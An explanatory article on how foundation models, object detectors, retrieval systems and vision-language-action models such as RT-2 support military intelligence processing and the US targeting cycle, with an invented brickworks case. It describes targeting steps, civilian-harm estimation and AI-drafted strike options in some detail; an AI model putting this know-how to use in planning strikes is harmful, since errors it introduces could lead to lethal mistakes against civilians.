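# Foundation models in military data processing and the human role in targeting

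## What are foundation models, and how does a military choose a target?

Foundation models are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, including some the models weren't designed for. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The best-known foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, work mainly with language. Armed forces now use these kinds of models to search, summarise and combine intelligence, and to prepare targets and strike options that an officer then approves or rejects. They also use older software, such as programs that pick out vehicles in drone video. Newspapers call this software "AI" too, but it works differently from foundation models and makes different kinds of errors.

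### Tokens, training and prompts

A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that reads and writes text. It handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Separate software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A one-page summary takes several hundred rounds.

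The weights get most of their values in pretraining. Developers feed the model a huge body of web pages, books and computer code, and at each position they compare its prediction with the token that follows. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. Suppose the text runs "the convoy left the" and the next token is "depot". If the model gave "depot" a probability of 0.05, the penalty is about 3.0; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The training program repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Grammar, facts and the standard layout of a police report all help to predict the next token, so the model picks up a good deal of each. But the penalty measures only how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true, which is one reason a model can produce a fluent statement that its sources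 do not support (a hallucination).

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers or intelligence reports in the format a headquarters wants. In prompting, the user types an instruction and pastes in the material, and the model continues the text with its weights unchanged. An analyst can switch from "translate this intercept" to "list every vehicle in these twelve reports" by typing a new request. With narrow models, those two jobs would need two programs, each with its own training data and maintainers.

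According to *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), this ease of switching tasks separates foundation models from earlier machine learning and also creates a security problem, since an army could adapt a customer-support model for intelligence analysis. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, offers such conversions as illustrations and did not test them. The paper also cites GPT-4's ability to navigate a map without being trained to do so. This is some evidence that the model can handle new tasks, but OpenAI has never published the contents of GPT-4's training data, so outsiders cannot check how new the task was.

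Foundation models can take inputs other than text. A vision-language model (VLM) cuts an image into patches, converts each patch into the same numerical form as a token, and gives text answers to questions about the image. Vision-language-action models such as RT-2 also output robot movements.

### What an object detector does instead

An object detector is much narrower than a foundation model. Its developers choose a list of classes, such as "truck", "tank" and "aircraft". People then draw boxes around thousands of examples in images, and the developers train a network to reproduce the boxes. Given a new image, the detector outputs boxes, each with a label from the list and a confidence score. Operators set the minimum score a box needs to be displayed. With a lower minimum, the detector misses fewer vehicles but produces more false alarms.

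A detector can label only the kinds of object on its list. If the list has no entry for missile launchers, the detector will either miss a launcher or label it "truck", and typing a request does not help. Somebody has to collect pictures of launchers, draw the boxes and train the network again. A VLM will attempt the question "is that a launcher or a crane, and what in the image suggests so?", though its answer may be wrong. Engineers can score a detector by running it on images whose contents they already know and counting the errors, but free text is much harder to score. Small detectors also need little enough computing power to run on every frame of a video feed. General models therefore replace narrow ones most readily in work with text, while for images the two kinds are often used alongside each other.

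The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining intelligence and managing targets, works this way. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes detectors that mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. A former technical chief of the programme said LLMs can take in thousands of those detections and look for patterns over time.

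A third kind of software, data integration, brings the feeds together on one screen. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, take Palantir's MetaConstellation as an example. According to the company, it draws on satellites, radars, acoustic sensors and ship-tracking signals, runs vision models over the images and language software over the text, raises an alert when the data meet a rule the user has written, and lets people ask questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one component will not always apply to another. They are right, and the distinction matters in practice. If a strike hits the wrong building, the cause may be a detector's false label, an old database entry or a language model's bad summary, and each needs a different fix.

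### Planned targets and targets that turn up

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines targeting as the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. American doctrine divides targeting by timing. In deliberate targeting, the staff know of a target early enough to plan for it. Analysts build a folder on the target, specialists work out which weapons would suit, and the commander approves, amends or rejects a ranked list. Dynamic targeting handles targets found too late for that planning, normally within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones.

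Both kinds of target pass through the same six steps during an operation: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The staff mostly use these steps to confirm decisions they have already made about a planned target, but for an unexpected target they have to do all the work on the spot, sometimes in minutes.

Outsiders know these steps from doctrine rather than working instructions, because the detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution. The Air Force released a revised edition of its targeting publication on 1 May 2026. The revision adds requirements on mitigating and responding to civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The previous edition describes the six steps at length, and an invented case makes them easier to follow.

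### One suspected launcher, step by step

Intelligence officers have marked a wooded valley as a likely hiding place for mobile missile launchers. In the find step, a drone's camera picks up a long vehicle under netting at the edge of the trees. The data are the video and perhaps a satellite radar image and an intercepted radio call. An object detector may have flagged the vehicle first by drawing a box around it in the video. The intelligence staff direct the sensors according to the commander's priorities, and in this step they judge only that the vehicle is worth examining further.

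To fix the target, the staff must establish what the vehicle is and exactly where it stands. It could be a timber lorry or a decoy. Officers in the combat operations division, which runs the current day's missions at an air headquarters, may divert a second drone from another job, though sometimes the air commander has to decide whether the diversion is worthwhile. Analysts compare the new pictures with the radio signals and what they know of real launchers. They first ask whether the vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type it is and, where they can tell, what its crew intends. In doctrine, the result is called positive identification and is treated as crucial to having a valid target. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), likewise placed positive identification in the fix step for dynamic targets. The staff also estimate how long the vehicle will stay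 within reach.

In the track step, sensor operators keep the vehicle in view as it drives off. They have to judge whether the vehicle that comes out of the far side of the wood is the one that went in. If they lose it, they go back to the fix step, or even the find step. Analysts can also play the recorded video backwards to see where the vehicle came from, which may lead them to a base that is a more valuable target than the launcher.

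Most of the deliberation happens in the step called "target". Targeting staff first assess the launcher's military value, meaning whether destroying it still serves the commander's objectives. Weaponeers, who calculate weapon effects, use data such as the target's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall to work out what would destroy the target. Others match the launcher with aircraft in range that have the fuel and the right bombs. The staff estimate the harm each weapon would do to civilians and their property. Here a farmhouse stands 200 metres from the road, so they might propose using a smaller bomb or waiting ten minutes until the launcher has passed the farmhouse. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the staff check the no-strike list. The commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the authority, must then approve the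 strike. Air Force doctrine favours delegating this authority to whichever headquarters best understands the situation.

The estimate of civilian harm informs this approval but does not decide it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out a decision made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and if the expected harm passes a set threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The commander should also consider what intelligence would be lost in the strike, since a launcher left alone might lead the drone to the depot.

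In the engage step, the aircrew must receive and understand the order, while the air operations centre monitors the attack. The staff confirm once more that the target is hostile. This is the last chance to notice a change at the site, such as a bus that has pulled up behind the launcher. In the assess step, intelligence staff compare new images with the effect the planners wanted, and recommend a second attack if the first failed.

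In practice, staff run steps in parallel to save time, and under doctrine, approval may take much less coordination when the aircraft that finds a target can also attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish the find, fix, track and assess steps, which mostly use sensors and surveillance, from the target and engage steps, which require labour and decisions. Object detectors help with the first group. Language models can help with the second because they handle documents and can draft options, so using them raises sharper questions about human judgement than using detectors did.

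### Too much to look at, too scattered to use

In Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CSIS, American forces had more cameras recording video than trained analysts to watch it, and some of the footage went unreviewed. Exact military figures are not public, so CSIS uses a commercial one. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of imagery from Maxar's satellites alone.

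A rough check suggests the figure is plausible. Maxar's *Our Constellation*, a later company page, gives a daily collection of more than 3.8 million square kilometres. At 2,000 working hours a year, 85 years is 170,000 hours, so an analyst would have to cover about 22 square kilometres an hour, which is a believable pace for someone looking for vehicles. If the satellites collected less in 2022, the implied pace was slower. The figure assumes that someone needs to examine every square kilometre, which an analyst interested in one valley does not. Will Marshall of Planet Labs, another satellite firm, told Stanford University that his company's satellites also send down too many images for people to look at, 4 million a day.

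Volume was half of the problem. The other half was that the sensors came from different makers and stored their data in incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts collected at separate terminals. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding chief of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort to bring AI into intelligence work, said in March 2026 that analysts had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. These figures are his recollection, not a measurement, and he has a stake in the story because he is now president of an AI strategy firm, according to the biographical note in *I helped build the Pentagon’s AI transformation* (Cukor, 2026). If he is even roughly right, a tool that made analysis instantaneous would have freed only 3 percent of an analyst's time, while one that halved the time spent gathering data would have freed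 nearly half. Data-integration software could therefore have provided much of the gain without a language model.

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to sort through thousands of hours of drone footage with computer vision. Katrina Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use it for targeting as well as surveillance. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees learned of the work and protested. Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards and has remained the main industrial partner. Maven used object detectors in its early years, and language models were added only later.

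## How do language models speed up work on reports, intercepts and documents?

Language models save analysts time mainly by doing the first reading of documents. Software built around a model turns speech and foreign text into English, finds the passages relevant to a question and drafts an answer with references. The analyst then reads the short draft and its sources instead of every document.

In an invented example, a headquarters collects 600 short reports in May about a disused brickworks beside a railway. Of these, 240 are in English, 210 in Russian and 150 in Arabic. They include patrol notes, messages from informants and 60 recordings of Russian radio calls. At about 200 words each, the reports total 120,000 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need more than eight hours to get through them, and would have to know all three languages. The commander wants one page on what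 has been arriving at the brickworks at night and who runs it.

### Speech and foreign text become English

A speech-recognition model first converts the radio recordings to text. It cuts the sound into short slices, measures the strength of each pitch in each slice and predicts words from the pattern. A language model then translates the Russian and Arabic texts.

A transcript leaves out tone of voice, pauses and background noise. It usually also leaves out the speech recogniser's second-best guesses, one of which may have been right. Translation narrows the meaning further. In one call, a man says that four *izdeliya* have come in. The Russian word means "products", but soldiers also use it for weapons. If the translation reads "four products", a search for weapons may miss the call. The software should keep the recording and the Russian text alongside the English, with timestamps. A linguist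 who doesn't have time to replay all 60 calls can still replay the three or four used as sources.

### Finding the right passages

The software next splits the reports into passages, or chunks, since one report may cover several subjects. A cut in the wrong place separates a statement from its context. For example, "they left before dawn" means little if only the previous passage mentions the lorries. In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) built a test from 415 public reports on conflict and security. They split the texts along section headings and stored each passage with its section title, page number and links to its neighbours, so a reader can go back to the surrounding text. Half of their passages had fewer than about 180 tokens. At roughly that size, the brickworks reports make 900 passages.

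An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even when they share few words. The software converts the question in the same way and then measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction, using the cosine formula:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

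Here q is the question's list of numbers and p is the passage's. If each list had only three numbers, a question with the list (3, 4, 0) and a passage with the list (4, 3, 0) would score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage with the list (0, 3, 4) would score 12 / 25 = 0.48, so it would rank lower. The score measures only how alike the lists are, so "No lorries came on 9 May" may score almost as high as "lorries came on 9 May".

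Embeddings also tend to blur exact names and numbers, so many systems add a keyword search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The embedding search may find a report from the informant who calls the brickworks "the kilns", while the keyword search finds a lorry's registration number. Solopova and colleagues merged the two rankings by giving each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A passage that comes third in both lists gets 0.0317 points, so it ranks above one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other, which gets 0.0307.

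If the software keeps only the 40 highest-ranked of 900 passages, an analyst will struggle to notice that it missed a relevant one, because the finished page contains no trace of it. The best checks are to reword the question, read some of the passages ranked just below the top 40, and search for a fact the analyst already knows is in the reports.

In Solopova and colleagues' test, a keyword search put at least one passage that the reference answer cited into its top ten for 93 to 96 percent of questions. On average, it found 89 percent of the cited passages for factual questions and 78 percent for questions about risk. These figures probably overstate how well keyword search works, because the researchers had used it to build the test and a model wrote the questions from the same reports, whereas an analyst who hasn't read the reports doesn't know which words they contain.

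Embeddings do much worse on some very simple questions. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 50,000 short generated texts about what invented people like. Each query, such as "who likes apples?", had two correct texts. Leading embedding models struggled to place 20 percent of the correct texts in their top 100 results, while keyword search was close to perfect. But when the researchers replaced words with synonyms in a small version of the test, the keyword search score fell by about 89 percent, compared with 39 percent for one of the embedding models.

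Weller and colleagues also proved that embeddings have a built-in limit. Suppose that, for every possible set of k passages out of n, some question must rank exactly that set on top, with a gap of at least 2γ between its cosine scores and all the others. Every set then needs its own question vector. Those vectors must lie a certain distance apart, and only so many of them fit into d dimensions, where d is the length of the list. It follows that

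d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. For 40 passages out of 900 and a gap of 0.2, d must be at least 68. The embeddings in the experiment had between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, so the theorem is no obstacle for a collection as small as the brickworks reports. The models nevertheless failed on a version with only 46 texts, which in principle needs just 12 dimensions, so the theorem cannot be the whole explanation. A language model did far better on that version. With all 46 texts in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly. This suggests using the cheap search to make a generous shortlist and a language model to re-rank it.

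Passing on more passages can also make answers less accurate, because many of the passages will be irrelevant. According to *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions that combine several facts fell from 57.5 to 30.5 percent as the text grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On single-fact questions, it fell only from 63.5 to 57 percent. Newer models can handle much longer texts, but the commander's question combines several facts, and accuracy fell most on questions of that kind.

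### Answering from the retrieved text

The software now pastes the question and the 40 passages into a prompt, with an instruction to answer only from those passages and to cite one for each statement. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model's weights stay the same, so an analyst can use a new report as soon as the software has indexed it. Solopova and colleagues also had the model output a fixed phrase when the passages did not contain the answer. At the brickworks, it is more useful for the commander to know about a gap in the reports than to get a plausible name that they don't support.

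RAG makes invented claims easier to spot but does not prevent them. Solopova and colleagues gave six models the correct passages, which ruled out search errors, and had GPT-5.4 grade the answers. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave flawed answers, counting minor faults, to 28 percent of factual questions, 38 percent of comparisons, 47 percent of questions that needed an inference and 70 percent of questions about risk. The last figure is uncertain because the sample of 250 questions probably contained only about eleven on risk. All six models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and stronger commercial models may do better. Still, the higher rate of flaws on inference than on factual questions fits the GPT-4.1 result. It suggests that an analyst should spend more time checking an inference such as "the site is probably a missile store" than a factual statement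 such as "three lorries arrived".

### Records of who, where and when

Retrieval suits questions that a few passages can answer. Counting the night arrivals requires every report, so the software also has the model extract details from all 600. The prompt lists the fields to fill: date, time, place, vehicle type, number of vehicles, people, and the exact words that support the entry. From one patrol note, the model might output "9 May; 02:40 local; north gate; lorry; 3; none; 'three covered lorries turned in'". An ordinary database can then sort and count the entries, which is more reliable than asking a language model to count them.

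When a report is reduced to fields, anything that does not fit a field is lost. For example, "He thinks it was three lorries, but it was dark" becomes 3, unless somebody has added a field for doubt. A simple program can check that the words quoted for an entry occur in the report, but an analyst still has to judge whether they support the entry.

Suppose the extraction produces 310 entries for arriving vehicles. Many describe the same convoy, so the software has to match them. Checking every pair would take 47,895 comparisons, but if there are ten entries a night, comparing only those from the same night takes 1,395. For each pair, the software compares the places, times and names, and it can pass doubtful pairs to a language model. For example, a drone log that gives 23:40 UTC on 8 May and a radio call that gives 02:40 local time on 9 May may describe the same arrival, and "Yusuf", "Youssef"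 and "Юсуф" may be the same man.

The software merges the 310 entries into 26 arrivals. If it merges two separate convoys, the count is too low. If it fails to merge three reports that all repeat one informant, a single rumour looks like three independent confirmations. The analyst should be able to open any merged record, see the entries behind it and split them again.

### Letting the model call other software

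An agent is a language model run in a loop with other programs. The developer gives the model a list of programs it may use, such as a search engine or a vehicle register, and the format for calling each one. When the model outputs a request in that format, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs another request or its answer.

In the brickworks example, an AI agent searches older reports for Yusuf, finds a lorry's registration number and looks it up in the vehicle register, which lists the owner as a haulage firm 40 kilometres away. This saves an analyst from moving between several systems, but if the agent matches the name to the wrong man at the start, every later search will be about him too. An analyst can check for this in a log of each request and result, which also shows where the agent didn't search.

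Long chains of searches seem to make citations less reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on answering questions through web research and compared each cited statement with its source. For the commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the statement only 39 to 77 percent of the time. When the researchers raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

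The method may account for some of this. A model did the grading, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to support. The open web is also messier than 600 known reports. But the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout, so a reader who only clicked on the sources would have noticed little wrong.

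### From 600 reports to one page

The model drafts the page in a required format from the retrieved passages, the merged records and the agent's findings. The draft might be 300 words long and cite 15 reports, and an analyst can read it and those reports in about 14 minutes. It has one word for every 400 in the source material. Summaries tend to leave out a report that contradicts the others, such as an informant's claim that the crates contain bricks. The analyst can ask for a separate list of contrary reports, and should read some of the reports that the page doesn't cite.

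The closest public test to this job comes from the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of evaluations run by the American standards institute NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 teams that built systems for searching Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian news. Most of the systems wrote English reports with citations, and human assessors marked those of up to 2,000 characters, about 300 words. For each topic, the assessors had drawn up an average of 16 questions that a good report should answer. The best system answered about 23 percent of them, or roughly four out of 16. An answer counted only if the cited source supported the sentence that gave it. In the system that did best on citation support, the sources supported 64 percent of the sentences. No system led on both measures.

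Those scores depend on a strict rule that every document cited for a sentence must fully support it alone. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) uses two more lenient measures. Citation precision is the share of cited passages that contain relevant information. Citation recall is 1 if the passages together fully support the sentence, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. Suppose the page states that four launchers arrived on 9 May and cites three reports, two of which are relevant and together confirm the launchers but not the date. Precision is 0.67 and recall is 0.5, but the sentence fails under the conference's rule. For a document that may lead to a strike, the strict rule seems right to me as a default, though it penalises sentences that accurately combine two sources.

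An automatic grader judged 93 percent of one system's sentences supported, while the human assessors' marking gave 64 percent. The true figure may lie between the two, because a strict model filled in the third of support judgements that were missing. Lawrie and colleagues write that citation accuracy is "quickly becoming a solved" problem for systems with reasonable checks, which fits the automatic scores better than the human ones. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) recommends automatic checks for sorting citations and human judgement for high-stakes claims. At the brickworks, software could flag the weakest citations, but an analyst should open all 15 reports.

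The last draft is a set of courses of action. The prompt adds the commander's aims and the available drones, and the model proposes options such as watching the north gate for three nights or opening a target folder on the site. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which an agent in Maven received detections from drone sensors and suggested next steps. An officer reading the draft sees only the options the model generated. The draft also doesn't show how much those options depend on earlier steps, so each one should list the facts it relies on. If the case for a target folder depends on "four launchers", an officer can then trace that phrase back to the word *izdeliya* and a recording.

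### Less building, more testing

Earlier language software needed labelled examples and retraining for each new category, as object detectors do. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes one such tool in Microsoft's cloud service. The ready-made version found people, organisations and places in Arabic and Russian text, but not dates, times or physical objects. It also identified names by linking them to Wikipedia, which is little help with people who are unlikely to have an entry, such as a local quartermaster.

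A developer using a general model can write the fields and a few examples into a prompt and try it the same afternoon. The prompt still needs testing, and Johansson and Riihonen warn that one tuned to a single scenario needs wide validation before anyone relies on it elsewhere. When they repeated conversations with Microsoft's Copilot on different days, its answers changed. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, but any system that picks tokens partly at random can vary like this.

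### Length, computing time and closed networks

The 600 reports come to about 160,000 tokens in English, which some models can take in at once. This would remove the risk of a retrieval miss, but a model that accepts a long text may not use it well. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models with questions about people and details that the documents did not contain. At 32,000 tokens, the best model invented an answer 1.19 percent of the time. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take in that much invented answers more than 10 percent of the time. Roig works for an AI vendor and generated the documents from templates, so the rates may not carry over to real reports. According to *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several models, including commercial ones, did well on some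 tasks with 128,000 tokens or more, but all models did much worse as the tasks became harder.

Long prompts also take more computing. Forty passages come to about 7,000 tokens, and sending all the reports instead means processing more than 20 times as much text for each question. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Each request an agent makes adds to the computing required.

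A headquarters with its own large servers can handle this more easily than a unit in the field. Johansson and Riihonen concluded in 2025 that language models needed a regional cloud service, while some of the older, narrower tools could run on a disconnected local server. Their conclusion is already too pessimistic for smaller models, since Solopova and colleagues ran one of Google's Gemma models on a single data-centre chip to write the 5,525 questions and answers in their test.

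They also ran it themselves because commercial services often refused to process texts about conflict. Microsoft's service could also reject a training job if the examples contained too much violence, although Johansson and Riihonen expected that a buyer could negotiate an exemption. CSIS reports that classified networks severely limit which models are available, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under-secretary, said that adding another model to such a network takes a lot of work. Analysts on these networks may have to use an older model than the public does, and an agent can call only programs on the same network.

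## How do models such as RT-2 connect images, language and action?

Developers have made vision-language-action models, which control robots, by giving existing vision-language models (VLMs) some extra training. The two kinds of model can share nearly all their weights.

### How an image becomes tokens

Suppose a satellite photographs the brickworks from the previous section. The image is 1,120 pixels on each side, and each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so it shows a square 336 metres wide. According to *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026), a typical VLM consists of an image encoder, an alignment layer and a language model.

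The encoder cuts the image into patches, for example of 14 by 14 pixels, and converts the colours in each patch into a list of numbers. Further layers combine information across patches, so the list for a piece of grey roof also reflects the walls around it. The alignment layer multiplies each list by a table of weights to produce an image token, which has the same form the language model uses for words. Developers train these parts on images with captions, adjusting the weights until the model predicts the captions well. An analyst's question goes into the same sequence as the image tokens, and the model answers it as it would a question about a text.

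The brickworks image makes 80 × 80 = 6,400 patches, which take up as much of the model's input as about 4,800 words of English. To save computation, a system may shrink the image first. Shrinking it to 448 pixels across leaves only 1,024 patches, but it also reduces a lorry from 40 pixels long and 8 wide to 16 long and 3 wide. Much of the detail that distinguishes a lorry from a launcher is lost before the image reaches the language model. An analyst who already suspects the north gate can crop the image to that area and send it at full resolution.

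### What a VLM adds to an object detector

An analyst can ask a VLM about something that isn't on any detector's list, such as "are there fresh tyre tracks leading to the kiln?" *OmniEarth* (2026), a set of tests on satellite images, includes tasks of this kind. In one, the model has to find every object that fits a description, which may include a comparison or a position relative to something else. A detector would need extra software to pick out "the two lorries nearest the railway".

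A VLM can also describe a whole scene in a paragraph, and some can process several images at once. Given images of the brickworks from 8 May and 10 May, such a model can answer the question "what has changed?" Running a detector on both images and comparing the counts would reveal three extra lorries, but would miss a new trench unless the list of objects to detect included trenches. The VLM's answer may also include differences caused only by a change in sun angle or satellite position, so an analyst still has to look at both pictures.

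Some newer detectors accept class names typed in words, which narrows the gap, but they still output only boxes and scores.

### Small objects, counting and location

VLMs learn largely from photographs on the web, and few of those look straight down. This shows most clearly when a test asks where something is. The usual measure compares the model's box with the correct one:

IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area the two boxes cover

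A perfect box scores 1 and a box in the wrong place scores 0. *GeoSolver* (2026) reports that commercial models typically averaged below 0.15, and attributes this to the top-down view and to objects lying at any angle. The paper's own model, trained for satellite images, scored at least 0.75 on 68.2 percent of boxes in one public dataset, compared with 35.5 percent for VHM, an earlier satellite-image model, and 25.3 percent for GLM-4.1V, a general model.

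The measure penalises small errors more heavily on small objects. A box three pixels too far right and three too low still scores 0.94 for a building of 200 by 200 pixels, but only 0.41 for the lorry of 40 by 8 pixels. That error is 90 centimetres in each direction on the ground, which hardly matters to an analyst who wants to know where to look. But an average below 0.15 is much too low to come mainly from errors of that size. GeoSolver's developers were testing rivals against their own product, and newer commercial models have come out since March 2026. Until someone shows that those do better, it makes sense to take coordinates from a detector or a person and use the VLM for questions about what is there.

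Counting tests vary a lot in difficulty. *Exploiting answer-invariant redundancies in satellite imagery for efficient VLM inference on edge* (2026) builds questions from existing labels on satellite images. The model answers yes or no to whether a type of object is present, then chooses a count of 0, 1–2, 3–9 or more than 9. Including images with none of the objects is sensible, because it shows whether a model reports aircraft on an empty runway. But the test puts three launchers and nine launchers in the same range, and a commander would treat them very differently.

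*UAVBench and UAVIT-1M*, which uses drone images, rates its counting questions as easy for 1 to 8 objects, moderate for 9 to 20 and hard for more than 20. It classes objects as small if they take up less than 3 percent of the image. The lorry at the brickworks takes up about 0.03 percent, so a good score on UAVBench's small objects would be weak evidence that a model can find the lorry.

Judging a model's counts requires both accuracy and mean absolute error. Suppose three images contain 4, 12 and 30 vehicles and a model counts 4, 11 and 22. Its accuracy is one in three, and its mean absolute error is (0 + 1 + 8) / 3 = 3 vehicles. *GeoSolver* reports both measures and warns that models often miss objects or take shortcuts when small objects are close together. *OmniEarth* adds counting damaged buildings after disasters, which is close to what staff do in the assess step after a strike.

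Telling a launcher from a lorry is a separate skill, which OmniEarth tests by asking for the exact type of object within a category. The test uses only 365 images, so the score of a model that gets half right has a margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points, and small differences between models could be due to chance.

### How RT-2 turns a movement into a token

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained two existing VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, to output robot movements in the same way as words. The same model could then answer questions about images and control a robot.

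At each step, the robot arm needs eight numbers. One signals that the task is finished, three shift the gripper in space, three rotate it, and one sets the gripper itself. Apart from the stop signal, the developers divided each scale into 256 equal bins. With bins numbered from 0 to 255, a movement x falls into

bin = 256 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), rounded down

Suppose the scale for forward movement runs from −10 to +10 centimetres (an invented range). A movement of 2 centimetres forward is 12 centimetres from the bottom of the scale, and 256 × 12 / 20 = 153.6, so it goes into bin 153. PaLI-X already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the version of RT-2 built on it outputs the token "153". Software then converts this to the midpoint of bin 153, which is 1.99 centimetres. On this scale, the rounding error is never more than 0.4 millimetres. PaLM-E had no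 such number tokens, so the developers reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the bins.

A full command in the paper is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The 1 is the stop signal. The 128 is the middle of the scale and means almost no movement along the first axis. On the invented scale, 124 would mean a movement of about 3 millimetres in the negative direction along the second axis, and 136 would mean about 7 millimetres in the positive direction along the third.

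The robot recordings came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. Each recording had a short instruction, such as "pick 7up can". The developers mixed these recordings with the web images, captions and questions that the VLMs had originally learned from, because training on robot data alone can overwrite what a model has learned about other things. Robot data made up about half of the mix for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E.

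When a prompt calls for a robot action, a filter restricts the model's output to valid action tokens. For other prompts, the model can output any word. The same weights can therefore be used both to answer a question such as "what is on the table?" and to move the robot's arm.

Brohan and colleagues built versions of RT-2 with 5, 12 and 55 billion weights. The largest was too big for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent between one and three commands a second over a network. The smallest produced about five a second. These rates are enough for moving a drinks can, but a lorry doing 50 kilometres an hour travels 7 metres between commands if it receives two a second.

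### What the trials against RT-1 showed

The developers ran about 6,000 trials. They mainly compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier model with 35 million weights that learned from the same robot recordings but without the web pretraining. The table gives the percentage of trials that each model completed.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (55 billion) | RT-2 (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training | 92 | 91 | 93 |
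| Unseen objects, easy | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| Unseen objects, hard | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| Unseen backgrounds, easy | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| Unseen backgrounds, hard | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| Unseen environments, easy | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| Unseen environments, hard | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of the six unseen tests | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| New kinds of instruction | 17 | 60 | 40 |

RT-2 was no better at familiar tasks, but it did about twice as well when something was new, and the largest version did more than three times as well on new kinds of instruction. These included "move banana near the sum of two plus one" and moving a can to a person with glasses. The robot recordings contained none of these instructions, so the model must have learned the arithmetic and the idea of glasses elsewhere. Still, RT-2 failed in about two of every three trials in the hardest new environment, an office desk with monitors.

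RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, so size could explain part of the gap. A separate experiment compared training methods on a version with 5 billion weights. Without pretraining, it completed only 9 percent of the unseen tests. With pretraining and then robot data alone, it reached 42 percent, and with web data mixed in as well, 44 percent. Most of the gain came from starting with a trained VLM. The paper presents mixing web and robot data as a key detail, but here it added only two points, and the mixed version did worse on unseen backgrounds. Mixing mattered more at 55 billion weights, where it raised the average from 52 to 63 percent.

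The web data didn't teach the robot any new movements. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding, and gripping an object by its handle. According to Google's announcement, *Speaking robot*, RT-2 has an idea of how to throw away rubbish although nobody trained it to. This is consistent with the paper if throwing something away means picking it up and putting it in a container, since the recordings included both movements.

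Brohan and colleagues also trained a version to write a short plan before each command. When told "Bring me a drink", it output a plan to pick up a 7up can and then the eight numbers. They give examples from this version but no success rate.

### The models that followed

RT-2 is no longer current. By 2024, OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, outperformed a 55-billion-weight version of RT-2 trained on data from many kinds of robot. OpenVLA also ran on one consumer graphics card. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works in the field and finds that most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion weights.

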